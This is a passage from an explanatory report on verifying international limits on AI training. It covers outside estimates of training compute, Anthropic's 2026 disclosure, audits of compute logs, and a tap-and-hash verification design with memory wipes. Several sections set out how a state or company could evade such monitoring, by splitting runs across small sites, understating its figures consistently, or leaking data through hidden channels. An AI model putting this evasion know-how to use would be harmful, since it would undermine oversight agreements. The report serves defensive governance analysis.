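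An owner can also change the pattern at its source by using software that gives waiting chips pointless arithmetic to keep their power use level. This protects generators and the grid, so a level load wouldn't by itself be suspicious. Training and inference can also run side by side in one building, and some training methods make the two even harder to tell apart. In reinforcement learning, for instance, a model produces many answers and learns from the ones that score well, so much of the work in the training run is itself inference.

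Strong, regular swings in power draw would be good evidence that a cluster was training a model, but a steady load would be poor evidence that it was not. Even a perfect record of the swings would not show the model's size or purpose, so an inspector would need other evidence to tell a permitted training run from a forbidden one.

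## Training runs estimated from outside the data center

Outsiders have to calculate the number of operations in a training run indirectly, because satellites and electricity meters don't record it. On December 4, 2026, Anthropic announced that public estimates for its models had typically been too high.

### Anthropic's correction

Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that set new performance records, with fewer than 10^26 operations. In many cases it used "considerably less". Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, announced this in a post, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). The operation count includes reinforcement learning, the stage that follows a model's initial training on text, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026),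 a discussion thread on the forum LessWrong.

Two US state laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, use a threshold of 10^26 operations to define the models they regulate. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news article, reports that Anthropic has argued since June for lowering the threshold to 10^25.

Anthropic gave a ceiling for most of its models rather than a figure for each, so outsiders can tell only roughly how far off their estimates were. Vladimir Nesov, who publishes such estimates on LessWrong, had estimated that the later Claude Opus 4 models used about 3 × 10^26 operations. Nesov now thinks that versions 4.5 to 4.8 were probably below 10^26, which would make the old figure at least three times too high. Nesov also points out that "most" allows for exceptions, and Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may have used more than 10^26.

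Epoch AI's list of models trained with more than 10^25 operations stops in mid-2025, before the period that Kaplan described. It gives 1.5 × 10^26 for Claude Opus 4 and labels the figure speculative. Anthropic told a writer in early 2025 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars, according to a note that Willison (2025) reproduced. Even with that information, Epoch AI could only place the training run between 1.1 × 10^25 and 10^26 operations, a ninefold range.

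### Three ways to count operations

If the developer has published the size of the model and the amount of training data, the calculation is simple:

*operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens*

Parameters are the adjustable numbers in a model, and tokens are the word fragments it trains on. For each token, training takes about six operations per parameter. Two of these, a multiplication and an addition, are for making a prediction, and the rest are for working out how to adjust the parameter. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for any one token, so the estimate counts only those. Meta disclosed that Llama 3.1 has 405 billion parameters and trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.8 × 10^25 operations.

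Anthropic publishes neither the number of active parameters nor the number of training tokens. *Claude Opus 4.6 Reasons More Over Harder Problems*, a review of one of its 2026 models, lists the parameter count, architecture and training details as undisclosed. Nesov therefore used the price of the Opus models to estimate Anthropic's cost of processing a token, and used that cost to estimate about 650 billion active parameters. Nesov then assumed 120 training tokens per parameter, or 78 trillion in all, which gives 3 × 10^26 operations.

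After the disclosure, Nesov changed the guess to about 450 billion active parameters and 60 tokens per parameter. The formula then gives about 7 × 10^25, a quarter of the earlier result. Because the assumed amount of data grows with the size of the model, doubling the size quadruples the result. The price had not changed, and Nesov reconciled it with a smaller model partly by assuming that Anthropic's chips work less efficiently when they serve customers.

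The second method starts from the hardware:

*operations = chips × seconds × peak operations per second × utilisation*

Training compute can be estimated by multiplying the number of chips, the length of the run, each chip's peak rate and its utilisation, which is the share of that peak it achieves on average. Epoch AI used this method for OpenAI's GPT-4 and, drawing on statements by xAI and Elon Musk, for xAI's Grok-2. Satellite images and power records could in principle support it, but they can indicate only the number of chips, and only for a whole site. How many of those chips worked on one run, and for how long, is usually secret. The estimate also depends on the precision of the arithmetic. An H100 performs 8-bit operations twice as fast as 16-bit ones, so an observer who knew the chips and the hours exactly could still be wrong by a factor of two.

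When developers disclose almost nothing, Epoch AI estimates training compute from benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fits a curve relating compute to score, using models whose training compute is known, and uses the curve to infer a new model's compute from its score. Its estimate is the median across benchmarks. To test the method, it left out one known model at a time and tried to predict that model's compute. The average error was a factor of 2.2, with a 90 percent interval of 1.1 to 5.0. The largest error in its published examples was for DeepSeek-V2, a Chinese model trained with 10^24 operations, which the method overestimated by a factor of 4.6.

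That mistake is in the same direction as the ones Kaplan described. A developer with better algorithms gets a higher score from the same number of operations, so the curve overestimates how many operations it used. Epoch AI expected this to make the estimate for Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro too high, so it didn't use the method for that model. It also doesn't use the method for reasoning models, which include most of today's leading models, because they do extra computation when they answer a question.

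Epoch AI rates its confidence in its entry for each of the 33 models on its list. Nine entries are high-precision, 14 are low-precision and ten are speculative. None of the high-precision entries is for a model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, and eight of the speculative entries have no number.

### DeepSeek's chip-hours

Some developers disclose much more. The Chinese company DeepSeek stated in its technical report on DeepSeek-V3 (2024) that the full training run took 2.788 million chip-hours on 2,048 Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips. The initial training took 2.664 million of those hours and used 14.8 trillion tokens. At $2 per chip-hour, the whole run would have cost about $5.6 million, which surprised many people because leading American models had cost far more.

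Outsiders can check these numbers against one another. V3 has 37 billion active parameters, which anyone can confirm because DeepSeek released the model for download. The first formula then gives 3.3 × 10^24 operations. At their peak 16-bit rate, the chips could have performed about 9.5 × 10^24 operations in the stated hours, so the training run required about 35 percent utilisation. Meta reported 38 to 43 percent for Llama 3.1, and DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic in 8-bit precision, which should have made 35 percent easier to reach. The stated chip-hours are therefore plausible, but a tenth as many would have been physically impossible.

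Checking whether DeepSeek's reported token count and chip-hours are consistent would give the same answer if it had used twice as many of both. Outsiders can count the released model's parameters, but they can't tell from the model how much text it was trained on. A company that wanted to hide how many chips it had could therefore understate both figures and keep them consistent. DeepSeek's report also acknowledges that its chip-hour total leaves out earlier research and experiments.

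### The size of a 10^26 run

The hardware formula can also be used to estimate what a run at the legal threshold would look like from outside. Suppose a developer performs 10^26 operations in 90 days on H100s, each with a 16-bit peak of about 10^15 operations per second, at 40 percent utilisation. Ninety days is 7.8 million seconds, so the cluster has to perform 1.3 × 10^19 operations per second. Each chip contributes 4 × 10^14 operations per second, so the developer needs about 32,000 chips and, at 1.4 kilowatts each, 45 megawatts of IT power.

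| Length of the run | H100s needed | IT power |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 96,000 | 135 MW |
| 90 days | 32,000 | 45 MW |
| One year | 7,900 | 11 MW |

Public searches start to miss many sites below about 100 megawatts. The 90-day run needs much less power than that, and with newer GB200 systems it would take about 13,000 chips and 27 megawatts. A developer willing to wait a year could use a site small enough to pass for an ordinary commercial building, although its competitors might be ahead by then.

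A developer could also do the run at a large, well-known site. Colossus 1 in Memphis has an estimated 340 megawatts of IT power and could perform 10^26 operations in about 12 days. Huawei's Horinger campus, at 81,000 H100-equivalents, would need about five weeks. Neither site would need a new building or more power than usual, since the developer could temporarily switch chips from serving customers to training.

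### Better algorithms

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithmic improvements reduce the number of operations needed to reach a given level of capability by a factor of about six each year. At that rate, a developer could match the result of a 10^26 run with 1.7 × 10^25 operations one year later and 2.8 × 10^24 two years later. The 90-day run would need 5,400 H100s and 7.5 megawatts after one year, and about 900 H100s and just over one megawatt after two.

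The sixfold figure is uncertain, partly because measuring efficiency requires knowing how many operations it took to train past models. If outsiders have overestimated that number by more for recent models than for older ones, efficiency has improved faster than they calculated. The same problem affects forecasts. Epoch AI extrapolated past trends to project around 30 notable models above 10^26 operations by the start of 2027, starting with xAI's Grok-3 in February 2025. If other developers have followed Anthropic's path, the true number is probably lower, even if the models are just as capable.

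Recent data from OpenAI are consistent with this but don't prove it. In November 2026 the company published the pretraining loss of its models since GPT-3.5. Pretraining is the initial training on text, and the loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that OpenAI's loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. It is impossible to tell from the curve alone how much of that came from better methods and how much from more chips. In a comment quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a staff member of METR, the research organisation that published the analysis, attributes a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research to gains in efficiency.

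According to 机器之心, Kaplan's post suggests that a developer could stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10^26 operations in a single training run, even if it didn't limit the speed of its research.

backslashN considers this very bad news for agreements that rely on monitoring computing power. One proposal, called Plan A, would make algorithmic advances public, on the assumption that inspectors were watching every cluster large enough to exploit them. The assumption fails if a few megawatts are enough. Nesov is less alarmed and thinks that the answer depends on how much computation the dangerous capabilities require. Suppose that Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 operations and that the methods discovered since then are three times as efficient. Another developer would still need 10^26 operations to match it, and more to match its successors.

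Even if Nesov's objection is right, the problem is only delayed, because a threefold margin lasts about seven months at a sixfold annual improvement. A covert project would also need to learn the new methods, many of which companies keep secret, but Plan A would remove that obstacle.

### Training in several places

An observer looking for one large cluster could miss a run that a developer has split among several smaller ones. Five sites, each with 6,400 H100s and 9 megawatts of IT power, could together perform the 90-day run.

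Leading developers already train across sites. Google disclosed in its first technical report on Gemini (2023) that it had trained the largest version in several data centers at once. Google owns fast private connections between its data centers, which a covert developer might lack. Speed matters because, in ordinary training, the chips exchange their adjustments to the model at every step. For a model with 400 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, one set of adjustments is 800 gigabytes. Sending it over a connection of 100 gigabits per second takes 64 seconds, while the chips may need only 20 seconds to compute the step.

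Researchers have found ways to exchange data less often. In *DiLoCo* (2023), Douillard and colleagues let eight groups of chips train separately for hundreds of steps before combining their results. This method used 500 times less communication than ordinary training and produced an equally good model. If the sites in the example exchanged their adjustments once every 500 steps, they would spend 64 seconds on communication for nearly three hours of computing.

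The evidence comes from much smaller runs than the ones an agreement would be designed to catch. The models in *DiLoCo* had at most 400 million parameters. In 2024 the company Prime Intellect used a related method to train INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on computers spread over three continents. By the first formula, that run took about 6 × 10^22 operations, less than a thousandth of 10^26. Larger runs may lose some efficiency when a developer splits them up, but a government that wanted to hide one might accept the loss.

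Splitting a training run across smaller sites defeats a search for large buildings, but the run needs at least as many chips. An observer who counted chips as they left the packaging plants would still find 32,000 unaccounted for. The developer would also have more sites to conceal and more employees who knew about them.

### Reinforcement learning

Kaplan's figures show that developers now get much of their progress from reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own best answers. The table uses figures reported by 机器之心 and gives the pretraining loss of several models beside their scores on AECI, Anthropic's internal index of performance on many benchmarks.

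| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

OpenAI and Anthropic measured loss on different text, so the loss column can only be used to compare models from the same company. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than o3 but scored 12 points lower. Mowshowitz concludes that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025 came almost entirely from the later stages of training and the shift to reasoning models. Some of the gain comes from the extra computation o1 and o3 do when they answer, so reinforcement learning alone achieved less than the table suggests.

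By a rough calculation, inference can account for more than half of the operations in reinforcement learning. Suppose a model writes eight answers to each problem and learns from two of them. Writing takes about two operations per parameter for each token, and learning takes about six. Writing eight answers therefore takes 16 units of computation and learning from two takes 12, so inference accounts for 57 percent of the operations. Its share of the chips' time is larger, because chips that generate text spend much of their time waiting for memory. If utilisation is 10 percent for writing and 40 percent for learning, inference takes up 84 percent of the time.

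This makes the run harder to recognise, partly because it blurs the difference in power draw between training and serving customers. A developer can also put the chips that write answers in separate data centers, including ones that serve customers, because those chips don't need to exchange data at every step. They need an up-to-date copy of the model and a way to send back the results.

The usual measure of hardware, peak performance, also becomes less informative. The roughly 1.5 million Nvidia H20s in China count as only about 224,000 H100-equivalents because their peak performance is low. But the H20 has slightly more memory bandwidth than the H100, and bandwidth often limits how fast a model generates answers. For that part of reinforcement learning, the H20s may be equivalent to several times as many H100s as the count suggests.

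### What total computing power still shows

Computing power is still important. Kaplan calls it perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because developers need it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning as well as for the final training run. Better algorithms come partly from those experiments, so a company with few chips would find them harder to discover.

A single training run can stay below the threshold even when the company as a whole uses far more computing power than a small covert project could. In the third quarter of 2026, compute and infrastructure cost Anthropic almost $10 billion, against $433 million in all of 2023, according to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. The 90-day run in the example would take 69 million chip-hours. At DeepSeek's rate of $2 an hour, it would cost about $140 million, or 1.4 percent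 of what Anthropic spent in that quarter.

The total computing power a developer controls is easier to estimate from outside than the amount used in any one training run. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) presents estimates of these totals for five leading companies. A count of all the world's chips is a poorer guide because, as Epoch AI argues elsewhere, most AI computing power probably doesn't go to frontier development, though the top companies' share may grow considerably within a few years.

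A developer's total computing power sets an upper limit on how much training it can do. If the chips at Horinger ran for a year at 40 percent utilisation, they would perform about 10^27 operations. Huawei could use those operations for one training run at ten times the legal threshold, for ten runs at the threshold, or for serving customers without training anything.

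## Training runs checked from inside the data center

Inspectors with access to a site like Huawei's Horinger campus could already confirm which chips it contains and whether they are switched on. To find out whether the chips are training a model, the inspectors would need either the company's records or monitoring equipment that engineers have only partly built so far.

Baker and colleagues argue that states could eventually combine six largely independent layers of verification. One uses security features built into AI chips, two use separate monitoring devices, and three depend on people, for instance through whistleblower programmes. A cheater would have to get past every working layer. Engineers have yet to build many of the technical layers or test them against a serious attacker.

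### What inspectors can do now

The simplest inspection is a count of the chips, and inspectors don't have to examine them all. If a share *p* of the declared chips is missing or fake and inspectors examine *n* of them at random, their chance of finding at least one problem is:

*chance of detection = 1 − (1 − p)^n*

If 1 percent of the chips are missing, checking 300 of them gives a 95 percent chance of finding at least one missing. In a hall with 20,000 declared chips, 300 clean checks would therefore make it unlikely that more than about 200 were missing. Each check has to establish that the chip is real, because labels and serial numbers might not have exposed the replica servers in the Supermicro case. Between visits, cameras at the doors and seals on the racks can show whether anyone has moved the hardware.

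Inspectors can also confirm that a data center is closed, since it should draw almost no electricity. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a survey by a self-described non-expert, concludes that the tools for checking workloads aren't ready to deploy. A treaty to pause training today would therefore probably mean shutting data centers down and relying on inspectors and satellites. The shutdowns would be expensive because the same chips also serve customers, but better tools would let the data centers reopen.

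### Auditing a company's own logs

Auditors could learn more without new hardware if companies kept detailed records of their computing. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes that leading AI companies regularly report how they divide their computing power among uses such as AI research, safety research and serving customers, and that third-party auditors verify the reports.

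*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes a system in which each company would keep a database accounting for all the chip-hours it used. Each entry would give the length of a job, the type of chip, the user, the model and the data. One example entry is a training job that used 96,000 chip-hours on GB200s. The company would publish totals for each kind of work, and an auditor would check them against the database.

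The totals could then support a cap on the share of computing power a company uses to make models more capable. In the example, a cap cuts that share from 66 percent to 20 percent, while the share that serves customers rises to 51 percent. Larsen and Dean (2026) roughly estimate, in the version on their blog, that a 15 percent cap starting in January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year.

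Dean and Larsen don't think their basic audit is robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would put companies under strong pressure to cheat. They argue that additional measures could limit the error to about 6 percent even under that pressure. The 6 percent figure is their own estimate, and the system is still a proposal.

A 6 percent error could hide a lot of training. At DeepSeek's price per chip-hour, 6 percent of what Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 would pay for about four training runs of 10^26 operations. If the 6 percent refers to a company's total computing power, the audit could easily distinguish a company that uses 66 percent of it on capabilities from one that uses 20 percent. But it couldn't confirm that a company had done no forbidden training runs.

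The result also depends on how auditors classify research, since the same experiment may make a model both safer and more capable. Lifland warns that nearly any limit on AI research can fail if a company does the prohibited work on chips that nobody effectively monitors.

### A record the operator can't rewrite

A log audit starts from records the company wrote itself. Rival governments would want evidence that is harder to falsify, because a government might help its own companies cheat. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* proposes a system for this case. The paper is a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI, and Cankaya asks experts to point out mistakes in it.

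The system relies on network taps, which copy the traffic on a data cable, and on hashes. A hash is a short string of digits calculated from a piece of data. The same data always give the same hash, but the hash doesn't reveal the data, and nobody can feasibly find different data with the same hash. An operator that hands over a hash therefore commits to the data behind it without disclosing them.

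For a single user's request, the process would go like this:

1. The request enters a group of AI servers through an optical fibre, and the answer leaves the same way. A tap on the fibre copies everything that passes, without knowing what it means.
2. The tap calculates a hash for each stretch of traffic and sends out only the hashes. The operator and the verifier both store them.
3. The operator keeps the traffic itself and a list of what each stretch contained.
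4. Later, the verifier picks some of the hashes at random. The operator has to enter the matching traffic into a sealed group of computers inside the data center.
5. These computers check that the traffic matches the hashes. They then run the declared model on the same request to see whether it gives the same answer.
6. They check whether the work was allowed, for instance whether the model was on an approved list.
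7. They release a result in a format that both sides agreed beforehand. If nothing is wrong, it may contain only the hashes they checked.

The operator fails the check outright if it can't produce the traffic or if the traffic doesn't match its hash. A different answer in step 5 means the operator's list was false or something malfunctioned, and either calls for an investigation.

The operator commits to all its traffic before the verifier chooses a sample, so it can't prepare only the parts the verifier will ask about. As long as the operator still has its old records, the verifier can also recheck them with better software, so the operator would have to worry about methods of analysis that don't exist yet.

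Taps on declared servers provide no information about undeclared ones. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026), which describes a similar tap, excludes undeclared computing resources from its scope. Finding them still depends on chip counts, satellites and informants.

### Why neither side has to trust the other's chips

The tap could produce false hashes if the operator made it, or leak the operator's secrets if the verifier did. A chip that both sides trusted would avoid this problem but may be impossible to make. Nuclear arms control researchers have tried for three decades to build electronics that rival states could both trust, and according to Cankaya they have succeeded only with extremely simple chips. Researchers have also shown that a factory can sabotage a chip without adding circuitry, in a way that even an electron microscope can hardly detect.

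Cankaya proposes letting each side check the other's devices. The verifier supplies the tap, and a splitter made of fused glass sends the same light from the tap down two fibres, one towards the verifier and one back to the operator. The operator has its own copy of the traffic, so it can recalculate every hash and would notice if the tap sent anything else.

The tap's light pulses could still carry hidden information in their timing or colour. The operator therefore relays the hashes through its own equipment, which converts the light to an electrical signal and back and sends it on at a different time. Another splitter lets the verifier's device confirm that the operator relayed the hashes unchanged. Both sides need to trust only the glass and a few other optical parts, which contain no logic and can be examined in a laboratory by either side.

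The sealed environment contains at least three sets of computers, built from different components. The operator, the verifier and a third party each trust a different set. All the sets receive the same data, and they release a result only if their outputs match.

Rerunning a large model takes powerful AI chips, which are too complex for even their owner to trust completely. Each side would therefore use a small, simple device to control the chips. The device would give the chips the inputs but not the expected answer, so that a compromised chip couldn't pass the check by copying it. The device would then compare the chips' output with the expected answer.

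This works only if the taps cover every connection, so guards, cameras and spot inspections are still necessary. Verifiers would also have to suppress other ways for servers to communicate, such as by radio or through power cables. Cankaya thinks keeping such leaks below kilobits per second is much more achievable than eliminating them.

### How many checks are enough

The formula for counting chips also applies to checking computations. The number of checks needed depends on how rare the violations are, not on how much work the data center does.

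| Random checks, all clean | Highest share of violations still plausible, at 95 percent confidence |
|---|---|
| 100 | 2.95 percent |
| 1,000 | 0.30 percent |
| 10,000 | 0.030 percent |

Cankaya gives the example of 200,000 chips that answer 17 billion requests a day. Checking about 11,000 of those requests, or one in 1.6 million, and finding no violations would rule out a violation rate above 0.028 percent for that day.

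That rate would still allow nearly 5 million forbidden requests a day, so a single clean audit is weaker evidence than the percentage suggests. But an operator that kept cheating at half that rate would have a 95 percent chance of being caught within two days. Cankaya thinks the system can deter cheating without being perfect, because a state that wants to stay in an agreement while secretly breaking it has to avoid detection every time.

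The calculation assumes that a check detects every violation it samples. This is reasonable for checking whether an answer came from an approved model, but less so for enforcing a ban on particular uses, such as fraud, because someone has to judge what the user intended. Cankaya suggests that AI inspectors inside the sealed environment could make those judgements, but lists making them resistant to manipulation as an unsolved problem.

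### Exact answers and false alarms

Running the same model twice can give different results, because computers round numbers and the order of the arithmetic affects the rounding. Suppose a computer keeps three digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100, it rounds 100.4 down to 100 twice and gets 100. If it adds the two small numbers first and then adds 100, it gets 100.8, which it rounds up to 101. A language model performs billions of such additions for each word, and small differences can eventually change which word it chooses.

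Cankaya argues that a verifier can reproduce the rounding exactly if the operator records the type of chip, the model's parameters, how it split the model across chips, the software versions and the batch size (the number of requests processed together). Only the batch size changes during normal inference, so the extra record is a single number. Cankaya has demonstrated exact reproduction with Qwen3 4B, a small open model, using software that isn't yet optimised for speed. Statistical methods instead allow small differences and test whether the declared model could plausibly have produced the answer.

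Any remaining mismatches could cause serious disputes. If one check in 10,000 failed for innocent reasons, 11,000 checks a day would produce about one false alarm daily. A verifier would soon wreck the agreement if it treated every mismatch as a violation, but it would give a cheater an excuse if it dismissed them all as faults. Cankaya thinks engineers have to learn the typical faults through testing, and the parties have to agree beforehand on steps for investigating a mismatch, with more disclosure at each step. The draft does not specify the procedure.

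### What the prototypes have achieved

Amodo Design, a hardware engineering firm, is building parts of such a system. Its *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* describes the firm's pilot, which combines network taps with recomputation on a rack of Nvidia H200s. Amodo Design has published figures for two components, hashing and memory wiping.

Amodo Design's *Network Traffic Hashing* tested whether one server could hash all the traffic on a link of 400 gigabits per second, a speed that data centers now use between racks. A server with a 32-core processor kept up when packets were 1,500 bytes or more, but not with the smallest packets, which can arrive at 595 million per second. A cheaper approach, which used the encryption hardware on a network card, levelled off at 162 gigabits per second.

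Amodo Design considers 128 bits the minimum hash length, because at the highest packet rate the first accidental match between two 64-bit hashes would occur after about nine seconds on average. The functions that performed best rely on a secret key. A key would help the verifier prove that its own device produced a hash, but in Cankaya's design the operator also has to recalculate every hash, so it would need the key too. BLAKE3, the only function in the traffic test that needs no key, kept up only when packets were 9,000 bytes long.

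A large data center may have more than 10,000 links to monitor, and a server on each would take up too much space. Amodo Design concludes that some verification plans will probably need specialised chips, which it has not yet tested. In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Cankaya is optimistic about such chips because stock trading networks already use taps built from programmable chips, and mid-range versions can hash traffic at the speed of these links.

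The operator would also have to store the original traffic or be able to regenerate it. A 400-gigabit-per-second link running at full speed carries 4.3 petabytes a day. Links that carry mainly requests and answers should be much less busy, but Cankaya lists the actual mix of traffic in AI data centers as an open question.

### Wiping a server's memory

Network taps record the data that enters and leaves a group of servers, but not the data that stays inside. An undeclared training run would have to store its partly trained model somewhere, so a verifier could require the operator to periodically wipe all memory and reload only approved models.

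In Amodo Design's method, the verifier sends a random seed, from which the server calculates enough values to fill its memory. The verifier then asks for the values at random locations and sets a deadline for the reply. If the server had kept something else in part of its memory, it would have to recalculate the missing values and could not do so in time. The firm assumes a reply time of 1 millisecond, in which its test processor can calculate 40,900 hashes. Recalculating a missing value takes at least 65,536 hashes.

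For *Memory Wipes*, engineers at Amodo Design wiped a Raspberry Pi, a small hobbyist computer, and ran speed tests on server hardware. The paper's figures for a rack, 24 hours of wiping with more than 100 terabytes left unwiped, are extrapolations, though some readers have taken them to describe a wipe the firm carried out.

| What the engineers tested | Result | Extrapolation |
|---|---|---|
| Filling a 1-terabyte drive | About 1 hour 35 minutes | More than 24 hours for a GB200 system with 15 terabytes of storage |
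| Filling the working memory of an H200 server | Speeds of its processor and GPU | 43 minutes for one GB200 tray, without storage |
| Wiping a Raspberry Pi with 2 gigabytes of memory | More than 1.9 gigabytes wiped | Less than 1 gigabyte left unwiped on a larger system |

The 24 hours are due to the drive, which averaged about 160 megabytes per second instead of the advertised 4,000. If the 15 terabytes were spread across 15 such drives and the server could write to all of them at once, the wipe would take less than two hours. Operators could also keep storage outside the AI servers, leaving only the 43 minutes. That figure comes from a correction to the analysis, which had originally left out part of the security requirement.

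The 100-terabyte figure seems to be the total spare capacity that solid-state drives in a whole rack reserve for their own use. The firm's estimate of less than 1 gigabyte appears to exclude this capacity. Which figure is relevant depends on whether the AI servers contain such drives.

Even 43 minutes may be too slow. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, an essay on checking inference, sets three thresholds and argues that a system would have to meet at least one of them to slow training substantially:

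- memory wipes every few minutes
- proof of what the chips were doing for more than 95 percent of their computation or memory
- recomputation that leaves less than 0.01 percent of the output channel's capacity for hidden messages

When the essay appeared, its author knew of no prototype that met any of these thresholds. They reflect one person's judgment and current training methods, but the time lost to frequent wiping is easy to calculate. A 43-minute wipe would take up 3 percent of a server's time if done once a day and more than a third if done every two hours.

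Much of the other engineering has barely begun. *Fides*, an open-source software testbed, cites a status review by Amodo Design of 17 pieces of work that the approach needs. It lists only four as active and most of the rest as not started or not on track, though its numbers add up to 18. Independent tests are under way. Lucid Computing, a startup, has fitted monitoring equipment to racks of H100 servers for a government-funded team to attack, and the team will publish failures as well as successes.

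### What the operator would have to reveal

The operator would have to keep customers' requests and the answers they received in case the verifier asked about them. This would be hard to reconcile with the promise of immediate data deletion that some customers pay for.

The sealed environment poses a greater risk, because a rival state's computers would process secret models and customer data there. At 1 kilobit per second, leaking a one-terabyte model would take about 250 years, but leaking a page of text describing a new training method would take only about 24 seconds. Cankaya therefore wants much stricter protection for the sealed environment than for ordinary servers, and notes that it may be as small as three racks. The verifier's computers could also send a message by deliberately disagreeing with the others, since each disagreement conveys one bit, so the parties would have to agree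 on how many disagreements to tolerate.

Zero-knowledge proofs might eventually remove this risk. They let an operator prove that a calculation was correct without revealing the secret inputs, so the verifier would need no computers inside the data center. The proofs are slow to generate, and in one test that Cankaya cites, an Nvidia A100 needed 803 seconds to prove a calculation that a 13-billion-parameter model would normally do in less than a second. With random sampling, 100 such chips could still supply the 11,000 daily checks in the earlier example. But the example assumes a model much smaller than today's leading ones, and nobody has yet worked out how to reproduce exact rounding efficiently inside a proof.

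Cankaya wants the whole system to cost less than 10 percent as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1 percent. The prototypes are too incomplete to test whether these targets can be met.

### Whether to check training or only inference

Some researchers want such a system to verify first that monitored chips run only inference from approved models, which would support a pause in training. Others want it to verify first that training runs follow agreed rules, such as a limit on operations, which would let some training continue.

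The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends a US–Chinese agreement to delay superintelligence until 2040. According to *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification* (Lui, 2026), the plan would start with inference only and add verified training later.

That order makes technical sense. A group of a few hundred chips can serve a large model by itself, so the verifier only has to tap the group's outside connections. To monitor a large training run, the verifier would have to tap the much faster links between groups or treat the whole cluster as one unit. Checking a served request also involves less data. A request of a million words is only a few megabytes, but to recompute one training step of a trillion-parameter model, the sealed environment would need a copy of the partly trained model and its training data, at least several terabytes in all.

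Because inference needs little communication, an agreement could also limit the speed of the links between groups. At 10 megabytes per second, sending one full set of adjustments to a trillion-parameter model would take 28 hours at one byte per adjustment. Training methods that communicate less often would make this limit less effective, but it is uncertain how well they work on the largest models.

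Lui doesn't dispute that training is harder to verify than inference, and she says inference checks are worth pursuing, but she warns against devoting most of the technical and political effort to them. A system that can check only inference can't support an agreement that permits limited training, and governments might find a complete pause much harder to accept. If engineers postponed work on training checks until a pause was in place, the parties would have no way to verify training when they wanted to resume it.

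Inference checks may also fail to rule out a contribution to training, because much of the work in reinforcement learning is itself inference. An approved model on monitored chips could generate data for training on chips outside the system, so the value of the checks depends on how many chips are outside it. Rodriguez and Cox, in a summary of the AI 2040 plan, estimate that about 99 percent of the computing power relevant to AI is in large data centers that countries could declare. One percent of the 20.2 million advanced chips in Epoch AI's count is about 200,000. If those were H100s, they could complete six simultaneous training runs of 10^26 operations in 90 days.

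## What different AI agreements would need to observe

Governments could limit AI at several points in the supply chain, and verifying each kind of limit requires different evidence. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, rates how well states could verify six example agreements.

| Example agreement | Verifiable today | After five years of serious effort |
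|---|---|---|
| Share knowledge of AI risks | Yes, with political limitations | Yes, with political limitations |
| Share AI chips | Yes, with political limitations | Yes, with political limitations |
| Pool resources for an international goal | Yes | Yes |
| Detect and respond to computational emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Regulate computations in data centers | No | Yes |
| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

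Harack and colleagues conclude that states could verify many AI agreements without speculative advances in technology. However, the agreements states could verify today are mostly agreements to share or pool something. In their assessment, states cannot yet verify rules about what other countries compute. Some of these rules would need much less evidence to verify than others.

### A limit on chip production

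To verify a limit on chip production, an observer has to know how many AI chips each manufacturer finishes and how powerful they are. Company filings already give a fairly good count for Nvidia, but published estimates for Huawei in 2025 range from 200,000 to about 800,000 chips.

Suppose an agreement allowed Huawei to make a million Ascend 910Cs a year, and outsiders could estimate its output to within 25 percent. Huawei could then make 250,000 extra chips a year without leaving clear evidence of a violation. The extra chips would be equivalent to about 190,000 H100s, enough for nearly six simultaneous 90-day training runs of 10^26 operations.

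Under Epoch AI's assumptions about production and installation times, a verifier who learned of the extra production when it started would have seven or eight months to respond before the cheater could use the chips.

A production limit doesn't affect chips that already exist, and the parties would have to agree on what counts as an AI chip. Harack and colleagues warn that the most powerful consumer graphics processors are nearly as capable as specialised AI chips, so an agreement might have to cover them or restrict their AI functions. MIRI's *Summary* of Scher and Thiergart's paper says most graphics processors outside data centers are too weak to need monitoring for now, but predicts that the boundary will move as algorithms improve. The two claims are compatible because the first is only about the most powerful processors.

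### A balance of chips produced and chips located

One check on a production count is to look for the chips:

*unlocated chips = chips produced − chips found at known sites*

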